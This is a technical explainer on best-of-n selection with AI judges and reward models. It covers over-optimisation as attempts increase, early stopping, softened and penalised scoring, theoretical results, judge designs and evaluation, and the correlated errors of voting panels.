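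The condition behind the 71% figure implies only that accuracy falls eventually. If the gap between the means is 2 instead of 1, with σc = 1 and σw = 1.3, n* rises from 259 to more than four billion. Average accuracy over all the problems kept rising. With a small Skywork reward model (1.7 billion parameters), it went from 32.6% at 32 attempts to 37.3% at 8,192. On the problems where over-optimisation occurred, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over the same range. A developer who tracked only the average would miss the problems where extra attempts did harm.

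### Stopping early

If accuracy peaks and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. The difficulty is finding it without knowing which candidates are correct. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the judge's scores:

1. Generate and score at least 32 candidates.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct candidates.
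3. If the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread, calculate n* from the fitted values.
4. Stop once the number of candidates reaches n*, and return the one with the highest score. Otherwise, generate another candidate and repeat the calculation, up to the planned budget.

For the four reward models with full figures, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of a budget of 8,192 attempts. It changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for three of them and raised it by 0.7 points for the fourth, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. With that model, accuracy on the over-optimised problems was 11.6% with the rule and 5.7% without it. But plain best-of-n had reached 19.0% on those problems with only 32 attempts, so the rule recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with more attempts. One likely reason is that n* can lie well beyond the true peak. On this evidence,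 the rule is better at saving computation than at preventing over-optimisation.

The rule can also do harm when wrong answers score higher on average but correct answers' scores vary more, because more attempts would eventually help. Only 1.4% of cases were like this. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the means would cut that to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

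HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds the peak using true scores from a calibration sample. It relies on their proof that, under fairly general conditions, the curve of true quality against n has at most one turning point. The method first collects responses that have both a judge's score and a true score. It converts each judge's score into a percentile u between 0 and 1, so that the average response is at 0.5. The percentile of the best of n responses has probability density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, the expected quality of the selected response is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1). HedgeTune finds the n at which this stops increasing, by solving

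∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The calculation is cheap and a developer needs to do it only once, but someone has to supply the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every candidate. Any errors in that judge will then affect the choice of n.

### Softening the choice

A system can also rely less on the top score without reducing the number of attempts. In soft best-of-n, it chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the coat example, λ = 5 would give the top candidate a 47% chance of being chosen and the correct price of £75 a 75% chance of being returned. Ordinary best-of-n was certain to return £75, so softening makes a correct answer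 less likely when the top-scored candidate is right.

HedgeTune can choose λ as well as n. Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a judge whose highest scores they had deliberately made misleading. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 attempts onward.

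In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimisation appeared, a well-chosen n or λ kept quality at its peak. Some of the small reward models disagreed with the larger one from the start, and for those the best λ was zero, which amounts to ignoring the judge.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

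A judge learns from ordinary responses, so its scores are least reliable for unusual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use this to correct the scores themselves:

1. Take a trained reward model and leave it unchanged. Record the internal values that one of its layers computes for each response.
2. Train a small second network to predict those values, using ordinary responses from the generator.
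3. For each new candidate, measure how far the prediction is from the actual values. The error is small for familiar kinds of response and large for unfamiliar ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the judge's score, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

The researchers trained the second network on responses to GSM8K problems, then tested the method on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, which isn't limited to mathematics. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached with up to 512 attempts, followed by the accuracy at 512.

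| Benchmark | Judge's score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the harder benchmarks, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score worked best. Using the score there did more harm than good, and subtracting a penalty only partly made up for it.

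Yu and colleagues describe a long, methodical solution to a laundry problem that reached the wrong answer. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, a short correct solution rose from 976th to first. The long solution also didn't give its final answer in the required format, which probably made it look unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rejecting badly formatted responses, which a simple program could also do. The penalty also doesn't help with common mistakes, because an error that many candidates share is familiar.

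Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's internal values more accurately but gave slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers' explanation is that a network that predicts well even for unfamiliar responses can no longer distinguish them from familiar ones.

### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

All these remedies adjust or replace best-of-n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) conclude that best-of-n is not, in general, a good rule to begin with. They measure success by average true quality and assume that the judge's average squared error is small on the generator's ordinary responses.

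A judge with a small average error can still be far off on a few responses. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the judge's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is 0.05. The judge could then score 99% of responses perfectly and overrate the remaining 1% by 0.5. A single attempt has a 1% chance of producing an overrated response, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, which may well get the top score. In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, best-of-n falls short of a good alternative by at least about 0.17 × √n × the typical error. They propose a different selection rule that limits how far the selected responses can depart from what the generator normally writes, and they prove that this rule is optimal and that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

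*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) changes both assumptions. It measures success by win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than an ordinary response from the generator, and it assumes that the judge rarely misorders two ordinary responses. Sriraman and Block reason that people usually train and evaluate reward models on comparisons, so it isn't clear that a true numerical quality exists.

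Under these assumptions, the shortfall of best-of-n has two parts, one that shrinks with more attempts because they make good responses easier to find, and one that grows in proportion to n times the judge's rate of ordering errors. Sriraman and Block prove that, at the n that best balances the two, no other rule using the same samples and scores can guarantee a result better by more than a logarithmic factor.

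| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | average true quality | win rate against ordinary responses |
| Assumption about the judge | small average squared error | few errors in ordering pairs |
| Best-of-n with the best n | not optimal in general | optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with too many attempts | can get worse | can get worse |
| Proposed alternative | limit departures from the generator's usual output | choose at random among the top-scored fraction |

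The results don't contradict each other, since one concerns average quality and the other concerns win rate. One very bad response can greatly lower average quality, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate. Average quality is therefore the better measure where rare failures can do serious harm, as in medical advice, and win rate is reasonable where what matters is which response users prefer. If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both analyses find that best-of-n is optimal with the right n.

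Best-of-n does better in practice than the 2025 theory suggests. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the proposed alternative or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues also call that alternative too conservative, because it rules out some unusual responses that really are better.

The right n is hard to know in advance, though. Sriraman and Block offer a simple rule that is less sensitive to it, which is to generate n candidates and pick one at random from the top 1/M of the scores. With 1,000 candidates and M = 20, the choice is among the top 50. Extra attempts define the top 5% more precisely without pushing the choice further into the extreme scores, and the proven bound on the shortfall no longer gets worse as n grows. A developer still has to choose M, which involves the same trade-off as choosing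 n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where that protection isn't needed.

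## How AI judges score candidates, and how to tell whether one can select

### What a judge reads and what it returns

With a reward model, scoring n whole candidates takes n calls, and each is cheap because the model writes no text.

Some reward models, often called process reward models, score every step of a solution instead. The system then has to combine the step scores, and the method can change which solution wins. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95 and another has four steps that each score 0.90. Multiplying the scores gives 0.60 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so the shorter solution wins. The longer one wins if the system uses the lowest step score or the geometric mean.

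Papers differ in how they combine step scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores from models that label each step right or wrong, and uses the lowest step score from the other models it tests. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses only the final step's score. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) removed a necessary step from solutions and checked whether a different candidate won. The winner changed more often with multiplication than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of reward model and benchmark. One likely reason is that step scores are at most 1, so leaving out a step tends to raise the product.

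A reasoning judge that reads one candidate at a time also needs n calls, but it writes an analysis in each call. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with and without this analysis. Writing the analysis made judges considerably more accurate, especially on subjects that require reasoning. Larger models gained less because they already judged better without it.

Other judges read several candidates together, which can reveal an error that is easy to miss in one solution alone. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem about the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The answer is 1/576, but 67 of a model's 128 attempts gave the same wrong answer because they assumed that every number was greater than 1. The same model then judged one of the wrong attempts 20 times alone and 20 times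 in random groups of four. It gave the attempt 10 out of 10 in 19 of the solo readings, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of the group readings. In one of these groups, another candidate had the right answer, and the judge found the false assumption by comparing the two.

The table gives the fewest calls each design needs.

| Design | Judge reads | Judge returns | Calls for n candidates | Calls for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
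| Reward model | one candidate | one score, or one per step | n | 8 |
| Reasoning judge | one candidate | an analysis and a score | n | 8 |
| Scoring in groups of four | four candidates | an analysis and four scores | n/4 | 2 |
| Knockout tournament | two candidates | a preference | n − 1 | 7 |
| Comparing every pair | two candidates | a preference | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 |

Repeating judgements or judging each criterion separately multiplies these numbers. So does showing each pair in both orders, a common precaution because many judges favour a candidate for being shown first, or for being shown second.

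### Finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria

A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives two candidates the same score. Kwok and colleagues paired successful attempts with failed ones from Terminal-Bench V2, and an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of the pairs. Their method, published in July 2026, removes the ties without training a new model.

It uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every score it might write. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5. For one candidate, the judge puts 60% probability on a score of 5 and 40% on 4. For another, it puts 90% on 5 and 10% on 4. An ordinary judge takes the likeliest score, so both candidates get 5. Averaging by probability gives 4.6 and 4.9, and the second candidate wins. In full, the method calculates

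score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ p(v) × v

where v runs over the levels of the scale, 20 in most of the experiments, and p(v) is the probability of each. For coding tasks there are three criteria. The judge checks whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

One pair of attempts shows how much information an ordinary score discards. Two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. The other gave up waiting, ran the original on a modified copy of the database and compared against that. Its query failed the hidden test. The judge usually identified the flaw in its written analysis, but described it so mildly that the score hardly changed. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale,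 an ordinary judge ranked the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the rest, so breaking ties at random would make it right 56% of the time. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probability, made it right 69 times, and a 20-point scale made it right 77 times.

Over the larger set of pairs, increasing the number of scoring levels to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using sixteen evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Judging on a single criterion ranked between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs correctly, depending on the criterion, and using all three together ranked 78.3% correctly.

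The method needs access to the probabilities, which some companies don't reveal for their best models. Kwok and colleagues therefore passed GPT-5.5's written analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read the probabilities from Gemini. With one evaluation per pair, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

To choose among many candidates, the method compares each with two others, then compares the leaders with all the rest. With 20 candidates for each Terminal-Bench task, the average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. When the method used a single leader, it made 2,570 comparisons in total, and the attempts it selected succeeded 65.8% of the time. A full round robin made 13,111 comparisons and reached 67.4%. Using a single leader therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the round robin's gain over the average attempt with about a fifth of the comparisons.

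The gains are smaller with stronger generators. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged three candidate patches for each bug, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Selection raised accuracy from the pool's average of 76.1% to 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible gain, since oracle selection would have reached 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 alone fixed 76.8%, so selection beat the best single model by 1.4 points, or seven bugs out of 500. Each pair of patches was judged on three criteria, eight times each, which took 24 evaluations per pair and 72 per bug. On Terminal-Bench V2, with five attempts by GPT-5.5, selection raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, compared with 92.1% for oracle selection.

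### Comparing candidates one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) also splits the judgement into parts, and tests whether the benefit comes from the comparison or from the separate criteria. Candidates compete in a knockout tournament. In each match, five judges compare two candidates, and each judge considers a different aspect, such as calculation mistakes or edge cases. Every judge sees the pair in both orders, and the candidate with more votes advances. Eight candidates require seven matches and 70 judge calls.

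The table shows selected accuracy when GPT-5-mini judges eight candidates generated by GPT-5.2. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions (here multiple choice), and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
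| Five aspects, no comparison | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Comparison, one general question | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Comparison, general question asked five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Comparison on five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

Asking the judge which solution was better, without further guidance, barely beat a majority vote on mathematics. Asking five times helped a little, so the extra calls explain only a small part of the full method's advantage. Judging solutions one at a time on separate aspects did better in all four columns than comparing them without aspects, and combining the two did best.

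Some of the differences are uncertain. HMMT has only 93 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the full method's lead over aspects alone runs from −1.1 to 8.6 points. Randomly redrawing the tournament bracket gave HMMT results from 36.6% to 40.9%.

A knockout uses fewer judge calls but can eliminate a correct candidate early. On the chess task, the judges picked the correct candidate in 87.9% of matches against a wrong one. If only one of eight candidates is correct, it has to win three matches in a row. It would do so about 68% of the time if the matches were independent. Comparing all 28 pairs raised selected accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7%, with coverage at 80%. The extra comparisons helped more here than in the Terminal-Bench experiment.

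A better judge could help more in some subjects than in others. With 16 candidates per problem, the tournament passed over a correct candidate on only 1.1% of HMMT problems, while 57% had no correct candidate. On Humanity's Last Exam, 28% of the questions had at least one correct candidate, and the tournament failed to pick one on almost half of those. Some of the correct candidates were probably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, with poor reasoning that gave the judges little to recognise.

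Users can also add an aspect of their own. When Guan and Du added a vote for conciseness with three times the normal weight, the chosen mathematics solutions were 8–16% shorter, and the number of correct answers fell by no more than three on any test. However, the tournament can use about four times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as judging each candidate alone on the same aspects, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

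### Why agreement with trusted scores can mislead

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores, such as human ratings, over a large collection of answers. A judge can do well on this check and still be unable to select the better of two answers to the same question. Suppose the two answers to an easy question deserve 90 and 80, and the two answers to a hard question deserve 30 and 20. A judge that gives 90 to both easy answers and 30 to both hard ones has a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, because most of the variation in those scores is between the two questions. But its scores are tied within each question, so they can't be used to choose an answer.

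Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, with reference scores for their quality. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. But 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. To isolate the variation within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its responses, for both the judge and the reference, and found that the remaining differences correlated at only 0.27.

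Ties made selection even harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 100-point scale and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the top scores tie, the system has to choose among those responses at random.

A more direct measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's choice − random pick) / (oracle choice − random pick)

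Each term is the average quality, or accuracy, of the selected answers. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four responses for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Calculating recovery for several other selection results puts them on the same scale.

| Judge and task | Random pick | Judge's choice | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
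| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Guan and Du, chess, knockout | 57.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 56% |
| Guan and Du, chess, every pair | 57.3% | 75.7% | 80.0% | 81% |
| Qin and colleagues, programming problems | 76.0% | 84.7% | 87.0% | 79% |

The last judge was trained for code, while the others are general models with suitable instructions. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods.

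Recovery depends on the candidates as well as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the good responses. Rescaling the judge's scores to match the reference scores can also improve the correlation, but if the scores stay in the same order, the judge still selects the same response.

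Stronger judges did better. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the possible gain, compared with 0.23 and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half the possible gain in this setting. The estimate is rough, since the curve behind it predicts more than 25% recovery at GPT-5's correlation of 0.27.

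In a test with 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to pick the better response instead of scoring each one separately cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could identify the better response in most of the pairs it had tied when it saw both together. The test included 500 easy pairs, which raised the recovery figures somewhat.

The advantage didn't carry over to sets of four. When the judge compared every pair in a set, recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12% versus 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% versus 80% for GPT-5. The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so they aren't conclusive. Kwok and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where an earlier pairwise method reached 73.3% selected accuracy on HMMT problems and separate scoring reached 63.5%, though the pairwise method had three times the budget.

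Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a judge picks the best of many candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges of research agents could find one sound attempt among four to seven flawed ones. The judges were less accurate at this than at comparing the sound attempt with one flawed attempt at a time, especially when they had to read long records of what the agents did. Part of this drop is expected because the judge has more comparisons to get right. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs would rank the best candidate above four others only 41% of the time if its errors were independent.

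### When a model judges its own candidates

The generator is often the most convenient judge, since it is already running and can handle the subject. Buvanesh and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, as judges of their own solutions in mathematics, programming and puzzles. When GPT-OSS-20B compared programming solutions in pairs, its selected accuracy was about 5 points below coverage with eight candidates and about 11 points below with 128.

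To find out why selection fell short, the researchers looked at pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. Let q be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. They split q into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

The first part, the squared bias, is large when the judge keeps ranking the wrong candidate higher. The second part, the variance, is large when the judge's ranking of the pair changes from one evaluation to the next. Averaging more evaluations pushes q towards 0 if the correct candidate has the higher score on average, but towards 1 if the wrong one does.

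In the experiments, going from 10 to 20 rounds of scoring cut the variance by 19–28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. Bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error after 20 rounds, and would make up an estimated 91–99% with unlimited rounds.

Their own method scores candidates in random groups of four, redrawn each round. On mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2–7 points higher than that of the strongest alternative they tested, and on programming it was about the same. Groups of eight increased the bias on programming, perhaps because it is hard to compare so many solutions at once. Even with groups of four, selected accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, also levelled off about 9 points below coverage when choosing among eight of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks.

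More rounds of judging therefore didn't fix self-evaluation. The experiments didn't vary how long the judge reasoned before each verdict, and evidence from other settings gives little reason to expect longer reasoning to help much. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found 96.5% accuracy at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort, with a similarly small difference on ambiguous cases. In Landesberg's test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35% and used more than 40 times as many tokens.

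Changing the judge helped more. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's candidates instead of Qwen3.5-4B judging its own, the accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so the gain may come more from its ability than from its being a different model.

### Testing a judge before using it to select

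A developer can test a judge on a sample of problems from the intended use:

1. Generate several candidates per problem with the same model and settings that the finished system will use. Leave out deliberately bad answers.
2. Label every candidate by a more reliable method than the judge, such as thorough tests or expert review. Check that enough problems have both right and wrong candidates, because the judge's choice makes no difference on the rest.
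3. Run the judge exactly as the system will run it, including its rule for breaking ties. Record how often scores tie and, for a pairwise judge, how often swapping the order changes the verdict.
4. Calculate recovery, and compare the judge with a majority vote wherever answers can match. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge that scored candidates freely added roughly nothing to a majority vote. The same judge became the best selector tested when the system restricted which answers it could overrule.
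5. Repeat the calculation with different numbers of candidates. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gain from selection on open-ended tasks grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, but over-optimisation can reverse such a trend.
6. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole problems, since candidates for the same problem aren't independent. Small samples can mislead. Landesberg found only 2% recovery in a trial where all four candidates came from one generator, as they usually do in practice, but the trial had just 24 prompts.
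7. Test again after any change of generator.

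## Repeated judging, panels and shared mistakes

### When another verdict helps

A language-model judge can accept a candidate on one call and reject it on the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) attributes this to the randomness in how language models generate text. Calling one judge several times, or calling several judges, and taking the majority verdict can reduce these random errors. But voting, like averaging repeated scores, doesn't correct a mistake the judges make consistently. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong candidate on 30% of calls, independently each time. The majority of three calls then accepts it 22% of the time, and the majority of nine only 10%. If the judge instead accepts it on 70% of calls, the majority of nine accepts it 90% of the time.

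Iyengar derives the exact condition under which this does harm. Let T_k be the probability that the majority of k calls accepts a correct candidate, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For one call, these are the true and false positive rates in the success formula. On a problem with solve rate p, the precision ceiling becomes

ceiling = pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k)

This falls when F_k grows faster than T_k, so k calls lower the ceiling exactly when

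F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

When voting makes a judge accept more wrong candidates, the ceiling can still rise if voting also makes it accept enough additional correct ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of candidates are correct. Of the wrong ones, 60% pass 75% of calls and the rest pass 5%. A majority vote over unlimited calls accepts 60% of wrong candidates, up from 47% with one call. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct candidates and always rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change their acceptance rate, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct candidate passes 60% of calls, voting raises their acceptance rate to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

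### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Eight language models had already judged every answer, and each simulated call went to one of them at random.

On MATH-500, replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong candidates from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for correct candidates from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. Because the rate rose by a larger factor for wrong candidates, voting slightly lowers the ceiling, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. On a problem where half the candidates are correct, these rates imply a ceiling of 64.7% with one call and 64.1% with nine.

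Those rates pool all the problems. When each problem is measured separately, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of them, and the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. Nine times as much judging changed selected accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The judges were making the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

On GPQA, by contrast, nine judge calls cut the acceptance of wrong candidates by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, from an average of 57% to 64%. The accuracy of the selected answers rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grows with the number of candidates because the ceiling has little effect until there are enough candidates that the judge is likely to accept at least one.

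Predictions based on average error rates are inaccurate here too. One gave a gain of 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain. Iyengar's prediction using each question's own error rates was within 0.2 points of the actual gain.

### Lenient judges and the veto

Majority voting helps little when most judges are too lenient, even if their errors are independent. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Taking a majority vote among these judges helped only marginally. AICET proposes a minority veto instead, in which a few rejections are enough to reject an output.

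To see why this could work, suppose five judges make independent errors, and each accepts 96% of correct candidates and 75% of wrong ones.

| Rule for accepting | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 96% | 75% |
| At least three of five accept | 99.9% | 90% |
| At least four of five accept | 99% | 63% |
| All five accept | 82% | 24% |

Under the majority rule, the panel is worse than one judge by Iyengar's condition, because it accepts wrong candidates 1.20 times as often and correct ones only 1.04 times as often. Requiring unanimity works far better, though it rejects more correct candidates. That tradeoff is often reasonable, and NVIDIA's olympiad system accepted it by requiring unanimous judgments. But if the judges share their mistakes, a wrong candidate that gets past one of them will often get past all five.

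### How many votes a panel is worth

Panels that use models from different companies to avoid shared mistakes can still have them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using three datasets with 100 human annotations per item. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

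A standard formula shows how that can happen. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 2.2 votes.

The shortfall persisted when Kohli changed the prompts, the amount of randomness and whether the judges reasoned step by step. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an ideal independent panel, even when they could use the correct answers.

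### Weighting weak judges

A panel can also give more weight to its more accurate judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. If a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, its acceptance should triple the odds that a candidate is correct. If another judge accepts 60% of correct candidates and 50% of wrong ones, its acceptance should multiply the odds by only 1.2. Weaver multiplies such factors together for all the judges and keeps the candidate with the highest resulting probability.

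The difficulty is estimating each judge's rates without labelling thousands of answers. Weaver infers them from how often the judges agree. If judges i and j err independently, then

P(both accept) = pT_iT_j + (1 − p)F_iF_j

where p is now the share of all candidates that are correct, and T and F are each judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates. Every pair of judges gives such an equation, and each judge's overall acceptance rate gives another. The procedure has four steps:

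1. Rescale every judge's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Use five to ten labelled questions to estimate p and to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an acceptance.
3. Drop judges that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless the share of correct candidates makes that plausible.
4. Find the acceptance rates that best fit all the equations.

Shared mistakes can make the method overestimate judges' accuracy, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy and judges that are wrong together also agree. If too many judges are worse than chance, the equations may have a second solution in which good judges are rated as bad and bad judges as good.

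With 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report these results:

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote over final answers | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Weaver with a fixed threshold of 0.5 | 88.1% | 52.0% |
| Weaver without dropping any judges | 90.4% | 52.0% |
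| Oracle selection | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Iyengar later used the combined scores the team had released to select the top-scoring candidate. On MATH-500, this gave 86–93% accuracy with 4 to 64 candidates, well above the roughly 81% from selecting by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, which is below the 46–49% from a single judge call and about the same as picking a candidate at random.

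Iyengar doesn't explain why this is so far from the reported 72.1%. The settings may be part of the reason. In the table, the tuned threshold and the filter are each worth 20 points on GPQA but only three to five on MATH-500, so a score computed with slightly different settings could lose most of its value on GPQA. A poor score also does less harm on MATH-500, because the generator solves 61% of its problems on at least nine attempts in ten, compared with 21% of GPQA questions. And some of the judges were no better than chance at picking GPQA answers, which left little accuracy for the equations to detect. A combined score that works on one subject therefore needs to be tested again on another.

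Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found diminishing returns as they enlarged the panel to 15 judges, which they attributed to shared biases on hard examples. They trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate the panel's combined score, and it kept about 98% of the panel's accuracy while using 99.97% less computation for judging.

### Discounting judges that agree too often

Weaver assumes that judges err independently. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, published in August 2026, describes a method that estimates the dependence between judges. It uses an Ising model, a statistical model of yes-or-no variables that influence one another in pairs. The model has one parameter for each judge's reliability and one for each pair's tendency to vote together. The method needs no human labels. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, fits the parameters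 to that guess, uses them to improve the labels, and repeats.

The simpler version assumes that judges' votes depend on one another in the same way for right and wrong items. The result is still a weighted vote, but a judge that mostly duplicates others gets less weight. The fuller version lets the pattern differ between right and wrong items, so a cluster of judges voting together can count as evidence of a known shared mistake, but it takes more data to fit. *Dependence-aware label aggregation for LLM-as-a-judge via Ising models*, the paper behind the method, proves that a vote that assumes independence can get a constant share of items wrong however many judges are added, even when every judge beats chance. In the same cases, the ideal rule's error rate shrinks towards zero as judges are added.

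Amazon tested panels of ten judges on three labelling tasks:

| Task | Equal votes | Votes weighted by reliability | Best method that models dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a text toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary acceptable? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These gains are much larger than Kohli's result would suggest, but the tasks and methods differ, so the findings don't directly conflict. Neither study measured best-of-n selection, where the judges compare answers to the same question and a few convincing wrong ones can decide the outcome. No weighting of the votes can distinguish a wrong answer that all ten judges accept from a correct one that all ten accept.

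### Generators share blind spots too

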